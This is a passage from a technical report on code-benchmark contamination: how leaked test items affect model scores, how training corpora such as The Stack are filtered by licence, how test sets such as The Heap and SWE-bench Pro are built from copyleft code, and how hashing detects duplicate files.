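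In another run, they inserted the questions during a short period and then trained on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, after which even 144 repetitions of a question made no difference to the score. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment and also found that the effect faded strongly, but with 144 repetitions it remained statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because their groups of questions were not quite equally hard, which would be the same problem that affects observational studies.

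Bordt and colleagues saw similar fading in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Inserting benchmark questions four times into a partly trained version raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and completing 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, so a leak early in their training may have little effect by the end. Leaks that recur are a greater concern, because questions repeated throughout training had the strongest effect in these experiments, and GitHub has dozens of copies of every HumanEval task.

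In their mathematics experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues trained models for up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount, and the extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the leak. The extra training lowered the clean models' loss on the test problems but raised the loss of heavily contaminated models.

However, a gain that has faded can return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four open models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. They also trained a contaminated version of each, adding five copies of the MBPP test set and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to the first 2 billion tokens. In the model whose progress they plot, the contaminated version's scores rose sharply at first, more on MBPP than on GSM8K, and then fell back to about the clean version's level.

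Both versions then went through the same clean post-training, using either supervised finetuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers. The contaminated versions again scored higher, by more than two points in nearly every case and by up to four. After finetuning, the advantage was confined to the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, there was also a smaller advantage on HumanEval and a variant of GSM8K, so some of the gain extended beyond the leaked benchmarks.

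The evidence for the coding half of this result is weak. For a test of 500 tasks and pass rates between 20% and 80%, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of five to six points, which is larger than the gap. Kocyigit and Yildirim also show coding results only for the larger models, because the smaller models' scores were noisy.

The effect of finetuning also seems to depend on the amount of contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues finetuned models on MATH's training problems, the loss on the test problems fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose for those that had seen more. They attribute the rise to the heavily contaminated models forgetting solutions they had memorised, which at this size outweighed their improvement at mathematics.

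### Sampling temperature and the length of the answer

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

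Long answers suffer most, because a single wrong token can take the model off the memorised text. If it picks the right token 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-token solution with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and a 400-token one with probability of about 0.02. More generally, if L_t is the loss on token t, the probability of reciting all T tokens is

P(T) = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T))

For most models, the loss fell over the course of the solution, roughly as E + A · t^(−α), where E, A and α depended on the model and the dose. If E is clearly above zero, P(T) shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total, and the model can recite even very long solutions. Raising the temperature can move a model from the second case towards the first. The largest model, trained with 316 copies, lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions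 of up to 100 tokens when the temperature rose to 1, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

These results are for mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the same pattern in code but did not test it. One difference is that a program can depart from the memorised text, for instance in a variable name, and still pass its tests.

### Controlled results on code

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 new tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task presents a program with one value missing, along with an arbitrary key and four options for the missing value. For example, a Python function might select records whose value is at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. Only a private list links the key to the right option, so a model that hasn't seen the list should be right 25% of the time.

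For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of additional parameters), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each answer was repeated 32 times in each of two formats. Every task could then serve as its own control, because only one adapter had been trained on its answer.

| Model | Language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points |
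|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

All four gains are statistically significant, and task difficulty can't explain them. Unlike the gains on MATH, they persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. However, the reworded tasks kept the same keys, so the models could still look up what they had learned.

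The sizes of these gains don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because the models chose among four values instead of writing programs. Singh also applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and used a much higher temperature for Gemma on SQL than in the other three cases. Different settings would probably have given different gains. The experiment shows that exposure after the main training can raise scores on coding tasks, but not how much an accidental leak from the web would add.

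The main contrary evidence comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*. They point out that a corpus often contains only part of a test item. If the task is to write code from a description, the corpus may have the description alone, the code alone, both in unrelated places, or both as a pair. They studied these kinds of exposure for writing, translating and summarising code in Java and Python.

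They first trained two small models from scratch, RoBERTa with 125 million parameters and GPT-2 with 150 million. After finetuning on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes, neither model gained significantly from any kind of exposure, even to complete pairs. Without finetuning, exposure to pairs raised GPT-2's score on translation from Java to C# from 10.0 to 41.5 on CodeBLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to the reference code. With only 500 finetuning examples, this advantage faded after roughly the first five passes. Kocyigit and Yildirim finetuned much more lightly, which may be why their contaminated models kept an advantage.

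Two larger models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, did gain from seeing descriptions and code together in training. Yang and colleagues could not retrain these models, so for each task they took 100 items from the models' public training data and made unseen versions by renaming variables and functions. In code generation, the models' scores were 5.6% to 21.8% higher, in relative terms, on the original items. For StarCoder on Java, one similarity measure was 25.4 on the renamed items and 27.9 on the originals. They found no significant gain from the other kinds of exposure they could test, so renaming by itself probably didn't make the tasks much harder.

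Similarity to a reference is a poor substitute for running tests, because it rewards reproducing the original wording and penalises correct programs that look different. The gains therefore can't be converted into pass rates. Yang and colleagues also had only five runs per comparison, so they could have missed small effects.

Their distinction matters for repository repair. A copied HumanEval file has each description next to its solution, whereas a SWE-bench issue and the code that fixed it usually sit in different parts of GitHub. Yang and colleagues conclude that evaluators needn't keep rebuilding benchmarks whose inputs and answers appear separately. That goes further than their experiments, which tested such exposure in the larger models only on translation. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI found that newer models could connect SWE-bench tasks with their patches, but it did not measure how many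 more tasks they passed as a result. A copyleft source file that gets into a corpus without its issue thread would expose a model only to the code, and none of these controlled experiments measured how that affects a current model's ability to repair a whole repository.

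## How are training corpora filtered by licence?

To filter a corpus by licence, developers must work out which licence applies to each file, decide which licences to accept, and choose what to do with code that has none. The Stack and its successors are among the best-documented examples of corpora filtered this way. The Stack and The Stack v2 came from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets.

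### The Stack

Kocetkov and colleagues started from GHArchive, a public record of GitHub events, such as someone forking a repository. GHArchive holds no code, so they extracted 220.9 million repository names from the events between January 2015 and March 2022 and tried to download every repository. They obtained 137.4 million, as owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. Excluding binary files, most files over 1 MB and exact duplicates, the downloaded repositories came to 92.4 TB.

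The researchers then looked for each repository's licence. GHArchive records the licence if the owner selected it through GitHub's website, and it had one for 26.4 million repositories. On the other 110.9 million, the researchers ran go-license-detector, a program that scans a repository for licences and returns possible matches, each with a confidence score. They found no licence for 82% of all repositories. The most common licences were MIT (9.6%) and Apache 2.0 (2.7%). The copyleft licences among the 20 most common results add up to less than 3%.

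In this version, licence labels applied to whole repositories. If several files looked like licences, the researchers took the most confident guess for each and accepted the repository only if all the guesses were permissive. They therefore excluded a project with both an MIT and a GPL licence file, but its files could still be included if they also appeared in a permissively licensed repository.

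| Stage, for 30 popular languages | Files | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| All licences | 1,633 million | 29.6 TB |
| Permissive licences only | 317 million | 3.1 TB |
| Near duplicates removed | 195 million | 1.45 TB |

The licence filter removed 89% of the volume. Since so few repositories had a copyleft licence, most of the discarded code probably had no licence.

According to Kocetkov and colleagues, the first release of The Stack accepted 18 licences. These included the MPL, the LGPL and the Eclipse Public License, weak copyleft licences that the researchers had mistakenly classed as permissive. BigCode's *The Stack Dedup* records that version 1.1 dropped these three and extended the list to 193 licences. The mistake affected less than 0.5% of the Python data, but an evaluator who builds a test from LGPL code still needs to know which version a model was trained on.

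### What the filter cost

Kocetkov and colleagues also trained 350-million-parameter models on different selections of their Python files. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed with one attempt and with 100 attempts.

| Training files | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licences | 13.1 | 36.7 | 17.4 | 53.6 |
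| Permissive only | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.6 | 45.0 |
| All licences, near duplicates removed | 16.6 | 44.0 | 23.0 | 61.0 |
| Permissive only, near duplicates removed | 13.9 | 37.0 | 15.9 | 54.7 |

At 100 attempts and with near duplicates removed, the model trained on licence-filtered code scored seven points lower on HumanEval and six points lower on MBPP than the model trained on unfiltered code. Leaked benchmark prompts don't explain the gap, which grew to 9.5 points on HumanEval when the researchers removed the files containing HumanEval prompts and retrained both models.

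The permissive model still matched a Codex model of similar size, which solved 36.3% of HumanEval problems when given 100 attempts at each. Removing near duplicates from the training data raised the permissive model's score by almost ten points, more than the licence filter lowered it.

The loss may have more to do with the amount of code than with its licences. The all-licence set had more than four times as many Python files before near duplicates were removed. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, about 236 billion, so the permissive models must have gone over the same files more often. The result for a third corpus, CodeParrot's GitHub Code, also suggests this. It includes copyleft code but has only 52 GB of Python, compared with 191 GB in The Stack's permissive set. The model trained on it solved 30.4% of HumanEval problems with 100 attempts at each, fewer than the permissive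 model.

None of this shows how much is lost by excluding copyleft code alone, because the all-licence set adds both copyleft code and a much larger amount of unlicensed code. A developer could recover most of the lost data by admitting unlicensed code while still excluding GPL code.

### The Stack v2 and unlicensed code

BigCode took the code for its next corpus from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). BigCode used the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch that the archive held in September 2023.

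GHArchive gave no licence for 96.9% of these repositories. For those, the researchers assigned licences to individual files, using a detector called ScanCode:

1. They searched each repository for files whose names suggest licence information, such as LICENSE, MIT.txt or README.
2. They ran ScanCode on these files to identify the licences in them.
3. They applied each licence to every file in the same folder and the folders below it.

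Suppose a project has an MIT licence in its top folder and a subfolder of borrowed code with its own GPL licence file. Both licences apply to the subfolder, and only the MIT licence applies to the rest. The Stack v3 (2026) also assigns licences this way. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a file counts as permissive only if it has a permissive licence and no conflicting non-permissive one. In this example, the filter would drop the subfolder and keep the rest of the project.

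Lozhkov and colleagues approve the licences that the Blue Oak Council rates as permissive and those that ScanCode classes as permissive or public domain. They exclude copyleft and commercial licences but, unlike Kocetkov and colleagues, admit files for which they found no licence.

Admitting unlicensed code while excluding GPL code is strange if the purpose is to respect what owners have permitted, since unlicensed code comes with fewer rights. Lozhkov and colleagues say they excluded copyleft code because they were unsure of "the community's stance" on training with it, and because there was relatively little of it. They excluded code under commercial licences because its owners do not intend it to be used commercially. They give no reason for admitting unlicensed files when they set out the rule.

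The counts for the first version are consistent with a low volume of copyleft code, at least by number of repositories. The other reason applies at least as well to unlicensed code, since nobody had asked its owners either. Copyleft developers differ in that some had objected publicly. Kocetkov and colleagues had already excluded GPL code because the GPL community had "strongly expressed" the concern that models and their output would violate the licence's terms. The exclusion therefore seems to follow known objections more closely than the permissions in the licences.

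Admitting unlicensed files creates a leakage risk for evaluators that the first version did not have. ScanCode checked only files whose names suggest a licence, so a GPL notice at the top of a source file did not affect that file's label. If someone copies such a file into a repository with no licence file, the copy counts as unlicensed and enters the corpus.

Di Cosmo's *Open Code LLMs and Software Heritage* gives 67.5 TB for the full corpus, 32.1 TB without near duplicates, and 2.4 TB, or 775 billion tokens, after language selection and other filtering. These figures don't show how much code the licence filter removed, because the released data had already gone through it. The drop to 32.1 TB is also larger than it should have been, because a bug in the earlier pipeline discarded more files than intended, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on The Stack v3.

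### How authors can opt out

BigCode also lets developers withdraw their code, whatever its licence. Developers can search for their repositories with an online tool called "Am I in The Stack". In the original procedure, a developer filled in a form and opened an issue on GitHub to prove they owned the account. BigCode would remove all public repositories under that username from the next release, and people who downloaded the dataset had to agree to use the most recent version.

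Few developers had used this option by the time BigCode trained StarCoder 2, the model family that accompanied The Stack v2. Lozhkov and colleagues accepted requests until 20 November 2023 and removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, or 22,066 files from a corpus of several hundred million. Requests have continued, and Kocetkov and colleagues list a version 1.3 of the original corpus that excludes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026.

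An opt-out has no effect on a model that has already trained on the code. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, the developer arborelia reported that The Stack v2.1 no longer contained their repositories but that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, on which StarCoder 2 had trained. Di Cosmo, who directs Software Heritage, calls opting out complex because it's often unclear who holds the rights. A request that covers one username also leaves copies under other usernames in place.

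### LLaMA's short list and corpora without a filter

Meta used a much simpler filter for its first LLaMA model. According to *LLaMA* (2023), it took code from a public GitHub dataset on BigQuery, Google's database service, and kept only projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licences. After exact duplicates were removed, the remaining 328 GB of code made up 4.5% of the material used in training. *RedPajama* (2024), an open recreation of that training data, limits its GitHub portion to the same licences.

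The BigQuery dataset contains copyleft projects, although Kocetkov and colleagues describe it as a snapshot of permissively licensed repositories. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) found 15 licences in the dataset and counted 785,567 projects under the GPL, LGPL or AGPL. LLaMA's developers would have excluded these projects, but a developer who used the whole dataset, believing it was permissively licensed, would have trained on them.

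GitHub Code, which also comes from BigQuery, keeps the copyleft files. At 873 GB, it was the largest released code dataset before The Stack. PolyCoder, a 2022 model, was trained on 254 GB of data that its developers collected from GitHub without checking licences. Kocetkov and colleagues think this data probably includes copyleft code.

Even LLaMA's licence filter applied only to its code from GitHub. Its training data also included C4, a large collection of web pages, and the filter would not have excluded a C4 page that quoted GPL code.

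### Which corpora still filter

Most of the recent open corpora in the table below still exclude copyleft code. They differ more in how they treat code with no licence.

| Corpus | Code with no detected licence | Copyleft code |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Excluded | Excluded |
| LLaMA's GitHub data | Excluded | Excluded |
| The Stack v2 | Included | Excluded |
| The Common Pile | Excluded | Excluded |
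| Common Corpus | Excluded | Excluded |
| DeNovoSWE | Excluded | Excluded |
| The Stack v3 | Included | Excluded |
| Function-aware fill-in-the-middle corpus | Excluded | Included |

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The collection takes its code from The Stack v2 and relies on that dataset's licence labels. According to Common Pile's *Stack V2*, a repository was kept only if every licence detected in it was on the Blue Oak Council's list. This left 218 million files totalling 4.8 TB, which is 7% of the full Stack v2 or 15% of the version without near duplicates. Unlicensed code probably accounts for most of the reduction, though other filtering may have contributed.

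Kandpal and colleagues are less strict about prose. They accept text under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms, much as copyleft does. They therefore include Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where programmers often post code.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) presents about two trillion tokens of text that is either free of copyright or under permissive licences. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), the code comes from the first two versions of The Stack, which the developers filtered again to keep only permissive licences, leaving 283 billion tokens. *MixtureVitae* (2025), another corpus that reuses The Stack, warns that the original filter is a rule of thumb and gives no guarantee for individual files. Both corpora inherit any mistakes in BigCode's licence labels for The Stack.

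Smaller collections for training coding agents follow different licence rules. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) keeps only permissively licensed repositories and rejects those whose licence is missing or unknown. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) uses 968 repositories whose licences must at least allow non-commercial research. Most are permissively licensed, but some are under the GPL, AGPL, LGPL or MPL. None of the 968 is a source of SWE-bench tasks, but another benchmark built from GPL projects could overlap with them.

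Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* is by far the largest of the corpora discussed here. It covers 224 million GitHub repositories and includes only files labelled as permissive or as having no licence. For this version, the developers downloaded the code directly from GitHub, finishing on 7 August 2025, and skipped forks with fewer than five stars. The full corpus is 113.7 TB. The training version, which leaves out near duplicates and low-quality files, is 15.9 TB, or about 4.9 trillion tokens.

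*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a clear trend in open code corpora away from volume and towards quality, licensing and governance. The record on licences is more mixed. The Stack has grown with each version and kept its opt-out, but since 2024 it has not required files to have a licence. It has always excluded copyleft code, apart from the early mistake with weak copyleft licences.

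### Filters built for legal and ethical reasons

Developers adopted these filters because of a dispute over copyright and consent. Some people argue that a model is bound by the licences of its training code. Kocetkov and colleagues report that copyleft advocates have made this argument most forcefully, but that others have applied it to permissive licences, which would mean that training on permissive code brings obligations too. Others hold that exceptions such as fair use in US law allow training on public code, in which case the licence may not matter. Kocetkov and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that programmers should have a say in training even if it is legal.

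Kandpal and colleagues give similar reasons for the Common Pile. They cite lawsuits against developers and evidence that many website owners do not want AI companies to use their work. They also want to be able to share their data, and point out that copyright complaints have forced the removal of datasets such as The Pile.

Clean test data is a side effect of licence filtering, and a filter can serve its legal purpose reasonably well without producing it. If a developer finds a GPL file in a released corpus, deleting it from the next version may satisfy the copyright owner. But evaluators still can't use the file as clean test data for any model already trained on it.

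The filters also focus on source code, but a test task may draw on other material, such as issues and documentation. StarCoder 2 was also trained on GitHub issues, and Lozhkov and colleagues list no licence check among the steps for preparing them, although they did remove pull requests with a non-permissive licence. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, took issues only from repositories with approved licences, and The Stack v3 contains no issues or pull requests. StarCoder 2's training data also included documentation from selected websites, including those of the Linux kernel and the GCC compiler, which are both GPL projects. The data could therefore contain the issue text and manual for a repair task from a GPL project, even if the filter had removed all the project's code.

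## How are test sets built from copyleft code?

Evaluators have built test material from copyleft code in two main forms. The Heap is a collection of whole source files from which researchers make their own tests. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of finished tasks in which a model must fix a bug or add a feature in a large project. To avoid leakage, The Heap's developers searched open corpora for copies of their files, while SWE-bench Pro's developers rely mainly on the licence.

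### Collecting The Heap

Katzy and colleagues wanted to spare other researchers the work of gathering test code and comparing it with training data. They cite earlier research finding that only 10% of studies involving language models made that comparison. Their collection covers 57 programming languages, from C and Python to COBOL and Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

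For each language, they searched GitHub for copyleft repositories written mainly in that language and created between January 2008 and August 2024. They downloaded up to 50,000 of these, starting with those that had the most stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Stars are only a loose sign of quality. Eight languages reached the limit, but the search found only 341 repositories in COBOL and 35 in NewLisp.

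GitHub returns at most 1,000 repositories per search, so a single query can't produce such a list. According to *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (Popescu, 2025), a master's thesis by a member of the team, the researchers searched one narrow range of star counts at a time, such as 100 to 150. If a range held too many repositories, they split it by the month the repositories were created.

The Heap accepts 17 licences from the three copyleft families.

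| Family | Licences |
|---|---|
| Weak copyleft | CeCILL 1.0, 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and C; EPL 1.0 and 2.0; LGPL 2.1 and 3.0; MPL 2.0; MS-RL |
| Strong copyleft | GPL 2.0 and 3.0 |
| Network copyleft | AGPL 3.0; EUPL 1.1 and 1.2; OSL 3.0 |

Weak copyleft files carry an extra risk of leakage because the first release of The Stack mistakenly included code under the MPL, the LGPL and the EPL (the Eclipse licence).

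After dropping files with fewer than 10 words or more than 10 MB, Katzy and colleagues had 96,990,250 files from 733,663 repositories. Two thirds were exact duplicates, and removing them left 32,666,778. The researchers ignored comments and whitespace when comparing files, so two copies with different licence headers count as one, but the published files keep their original text.

| Language | Repositories | Files | Distinct files | Share kept |
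|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 8,023 | 122,788 | 106,583 | 87% |
| Java | 50,000 | 6,989,601 | 5,168,193 | 74% |
| Python | 50,000 | 2,290,182 | 1,595,919 | 70% |
| COBOL | 341 | 2,242 | 1,172 | 52% |
| C | 50,000 | 16,585,280 | 3,076,470 | 19% |
| R | 44,993 | 589,139 | 11,679 | 2% |

C lost four fifths of its files, probably because C projects often include complete copies of other people's libraries. Nearly 45,000 R repositories yielded only about one distinct file for every four repositories. Copying alone seems unlikely to explain so low a number, and a fault in the step that strips comments could also have made different files look identical. This is worth checking before testing models on R.

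### Why copyleft, and why they also checked for copies

Katzy and colleagues chose copyleft code because many large corpora already exclude it. They also expect the legal risk to deter developers from training on The Heap.

Neither reason is secure. Popescu used surveys published in 2023 to identify 53 models trained on whole code files, and the developers of only 23 said they had used only permissively licensed code. A copyleft licence deters only developers who think it might bind them. Those who believe that fair use covers training have no reason to avoid The Heap, which they can download whole from Hugging Face. Katzy and colleagues intend it for research only, but they released it there under GPL 3.0, which permits commercial use. However, The Heap records the original licence of every file, so developers who filter by licence can recognise the files and leave them out.

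Programmers also copy code between projects without regard to licences. Katzy and colleagues therefore compared their files with five open corpora: The Stack, The Stack v2, RedPajama, GitHub Code and CodeParrot, a set of Python files from BigQuery. For each corpus, every file in The Heap has one true-or-false flag showing whether the corpus contains an exact duplicate and another for near duplicates, meaning files with a measured similarity above 0.7.

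The sample entry is `kernel.lisp`, a 125-line Common Lisp file from a GPL 2.0 repository with 571 stars. Its flags indicate an exact duplicate in The Stack v2 and no match in The Stack. A researcher could therefore use the file to test a model whose only training code came from The Stack, but not to test StarCoder 2, which was trained on The Stack v2.

Katzy and colleagues left flagged files in the download because a file that is useless for testing one model may be fine for another. The user therefore has to select the clean rows, and the instructions include a short filter for this. For a model trained on RedPajama, the filter keeps a row only if both RedPajama flags are false. A researcher who skips this step may test on a mixture of seen and unseen files. A fair comparison of several models needs rows that are clean for every model's training corpus.

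Katzy and colleagues don't report how many of the 32.7 million files have a flag, but an earlier Java collection from the same group gives some idea.

### StackLessV2

Popescu built StackLessV2 to test models trained on The Stack v2. StackLessV2 draws on about 10,000 Java repositories licensed under GPL 2.0, GPL 3.0 or AGPL 3.0, all created by the end of April 2024. The table shows how many files each step removed.

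| Step | Files (millions) |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 7.80 |
| Removed as machine-generated | 0.04 |
| Removed as exact duplicates within the set | 4.73 |
| Removed as exact duplicates of files in The Stack v2 | 0.90 |
| Left in StackLessV2 | 2.13 |
| Flagged as near duplicates of files in The Stack v2 | 0.80 |
| Left without a flag | 1.33 |

Before the comparison with The Stack v2, the set had 3.03 million distinct files. The Stack v2 contained exact duplicates of 30% of them and near duplicates of another 26%. If Popescu had relied on the licence alone, more than half of the test files would have had a match in StarCoder 2's training corpus, even though that corpus excludes copyleft code.

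The near-duplicate figure is the less certain of the two. Popescu set the search to catch as many duplicates as possible, even if that meant some false matches, and unrelated Java files can share a lot of standard code. But this search didn't strip comments, so some of the near duplicates may be exact copies with a different header. Leakage doesn't depend on which project copied the other. If a GPL project borrowed a file from an MIT project, training on the MIT project still exposes a model to the test file.

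### What "contamination-free" covers

Katzy and colleagues call The Heap "contamination-free" in their paper's subtitle. At most, this is true of unflagged files when the model's training code came only from the five corpora they checked.

Katzy and colleagues could not check The Pile or CodeClippy, another collection of GitHub code, for duplicates. Their check strips comments, which requires knowing each file's programming language, and neither corpus records this reliably. The Pile lost the information when it was taken down and re-uploaded, and CodeClippy pairs files with the wrong names. Popescu shows a CodeClippy entry with a JavaScript filename, `app.js`, that contains CSS, a language for styling web pages. Software can guess a file's language, but they worried that a wrong guess would hide a duplicate.

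They say they excluded both corpora to guarantee clean data, but excluding a corpus from the search does not reduce the overlap with it. The Pile was the most widely used named dataset in Popescu's survey, with 12 models, and The Heap has no flags for it. A partial check was possible, as a separate analysis by Popescu shows. It compared files from The Pile and CodeClippy with copyleft code without needing to know the files' language, and found exact copies in both.

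The Heap has to be compared with each new training corpus. Katzy and colleagues plan to do this as datasets come out, but the December 2025 revision of their paper still lists the same five datasets. The crawl for The Stack v3 ended in August 2025, a year after The Heap's cutoff, so it could include unlicensed copies of any file in The Heap. Hugging Face publishes a fingerprint of each file's contents, which a researcher could use to look for exact copies without downloading the code, but this would miss a copy with even one changed comment.

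The comparison can't guarantee that current language models have not trained on The Heap, because many developers don't publish their corpora. Popescu's claim that it does is too strong. Katzy and colleagues hope that membership inference, a family of methods for judging from a model's behaviour whether it trained on particular data, will eventually help.

Even for the five corpora, the search compares only whole files. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that smaller duplicates may remain, such as a single function copied into a much longer file.

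### What researchers have done with the files

The Heap has no problem statements or unit tests. Researchers can make a test by hiding part of a file, having a model fill the gap and comparing the result with the original text. This is easy to do for thousands of files, but less reliable than running unit tests. The early studies mostly used the data to investigate how models behave, and did not rank them by programming skill.

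Popescu describes two studies of StarCoder 2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. In one, researchers used StackLessV2 to study attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens when processing a given token. The weights form a grid, which they treated as an image. They had the models fill gaps at random places in Java files and trained a vision model to encode the grids. They then ran 11,000 completions on specific kinds of gap, such as closing brackets, variable names and Boolean operators.

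The models used at most 8.6% of the possible locations for attention patterns, and the patterns differed between correct and incorrect completions. The researchers left out near duplicates because a mixture of seen and unseen files would have made it hard to tell whether a pattern reflected the task or memorisation of a file.

The other study measured how much training data an attacker could extract from the models before and after finetuning. The researchers finetuned the models on Java files from The Heap, leaving out duplicates of the original training data to help distinguish what a model memorised during finetuning from what it had memorised earlier. They recovered about 55% of the extractable samples of original training data from the largest model before finetuning and 23.5% after. This fits the experiments in which the effect of leaked benchmark questions faded with further training.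 They also recovered about 63% of the finetuning samples from the smallest model. The files from The Heap used for finetuning are no longer clean test data for the finetuned models.

Witte, also at Delft University of Technology, used The Heap to study self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments in which programmers admit that their code is a temporary fix. Witte labelled more than 5 million Java files for such comments, then measured how well three models, SmolLM2, StarCoder 2 and Mellum, write missing comments and methods with and without the technical-debt comments in the input. The labelled files make up nearly all of The Heap's 5.17 million Java files, so they almost certainly include many flagged ones. The completion tests would need a narrower selection to exclude files the models had seen.

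### How SWE-bench Pro turns commits into tasks

Deng and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro from 41 repositories. They divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public copyleft projects | Tasks and results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other public copyleft projects | Neither tasks nor results |
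| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Results only |

The original SWE-bench begins with a merged pull request that resolves an issue. Deng and colleagues begin with two consecutive commits, which are saved states of a project, and so can also use changes that nobody had described in an issue. They make a task as follows:

1. They find a pair of commits in which the newer one fixes a bug or adds a feature.
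2. They separate the changes to test files, called the test patch, from all the other changes, which become the gold patch.
3. They add the test patch to the older commit and check that tests fail, then add the gold patch and check that they all pass.
4. They run the tests three times and discard any that give inconsistent results. Human reviewers also remove tests that are irrelevant or too broad.
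5. Human writers produce a task description from the commit messages, pull requests and issues.

The description has a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. If a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements generally give the wording. This avoids some of the unfair failures that occur when a hidden test requires something that isn't in the issue. One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every published book. Its BookWorm component took book details mainly from Amazon and ISBNdb, and the model must add Google Books as a fallback.

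Deng and colleagues excluded very small changes. The average gold patch edits 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench. They say that each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, so that a model can't do well by knowing one project. That can't be true of every repository in the commercial set, which averages 15 tasks per repository.

Rewriting the descriptions gives some protection against leakage, because a model can't simply match the text to an old GitHub issue. It doesn't protect the gold patch, which for the public and held-out sets is still the project's own code. Anyone can find that code in the repository's history.

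### A legal barrier without a search

Deng and colleagues rely on the licence to keep the gold patches in these two sets out of commercial training data. They argue that copyleft "creates legal barriers to their inclusion in commercial training corpora", so a commercial model is unlikely to have seen the code. On their project page, they call the licence a "legal deterrent". In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they go further and say that copyleft licences legally restrict the use of the code in commercial training.

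"Deterrent" is the better word, since it is still unsettled whether the GPL's conditions apply to a trained model.

Unlike Katzy and colleagues, Deng and colleagues do not report searching any corpus for their test code. The results for StackLessV2 suggest that they should have searched. Its figure of 56% shows that code under a strong copyleft licence can still overlap a great deal with a corpus built to exclude it, although the figure is not an estimate for SWE-bench Pro, which has no Java tasks and draws on far fewer projects. Searching the open corpora for files from 11 public repositories would also be a much smaller job than checking The Heap. The search would not show directly whether closed models were trained on the test code, but it could identify tasks whose solutions are already circulating under another licence or none.

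The held-out set addresses a different risk, that developers tune a model to the public tasks. Such a model may score higher on those tasks than on the held-out ones. But the code for both sets is on GitHub under copyleft licences, so a developer who ignored licences could have trained on both. The model might then do equally well on the two sets, and comparing its scores would not reveal the leak.

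The commercial set relies on private code rather than copyleft licences. Scale AI obtained the code by buying codebases, acquiring companies and drawing on startups that its employees had founded. A web crawl should not have collected these repositories, but the code can still leak through the prompts that evaluators send to a commercial model.

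## How is remaining overlap found and removed?

A licence filter relies on a file's label, so it can't detect a copy whose label is wrong or missing. Researchers have to compare the text itself to find such copies. Evaluators then drop test files that a known corpus already contains, and developers drop training documents that contain known tests. The fastest methods find only identical text. Catching altered copies takes more computing time and produces more false matches.

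### Identical files

To compare The Heap with open corpora, Katzy and colleagues stripped the comments and whitespace from every file, then computed the SHA-256 hash of what remained, a 256-bit number that depends on every character of the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do, so the researchers could check a test file by looking up its hash in a list of hashes from the corpus.

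Removing comments lets the evaluator detect a copy even if its licence notice has changed, but removing whitespace can occasionally produce a false match. In Python, indentation determines whether a line belongs to a loop, so two programs that behave differently can look identical without it. A false match makes the evaluator discard a usable test file, but it doesn't let a leaked one through.

Exact matching fails as soon as someone changes the code itself, even if they only rename a variable.

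### Similar files

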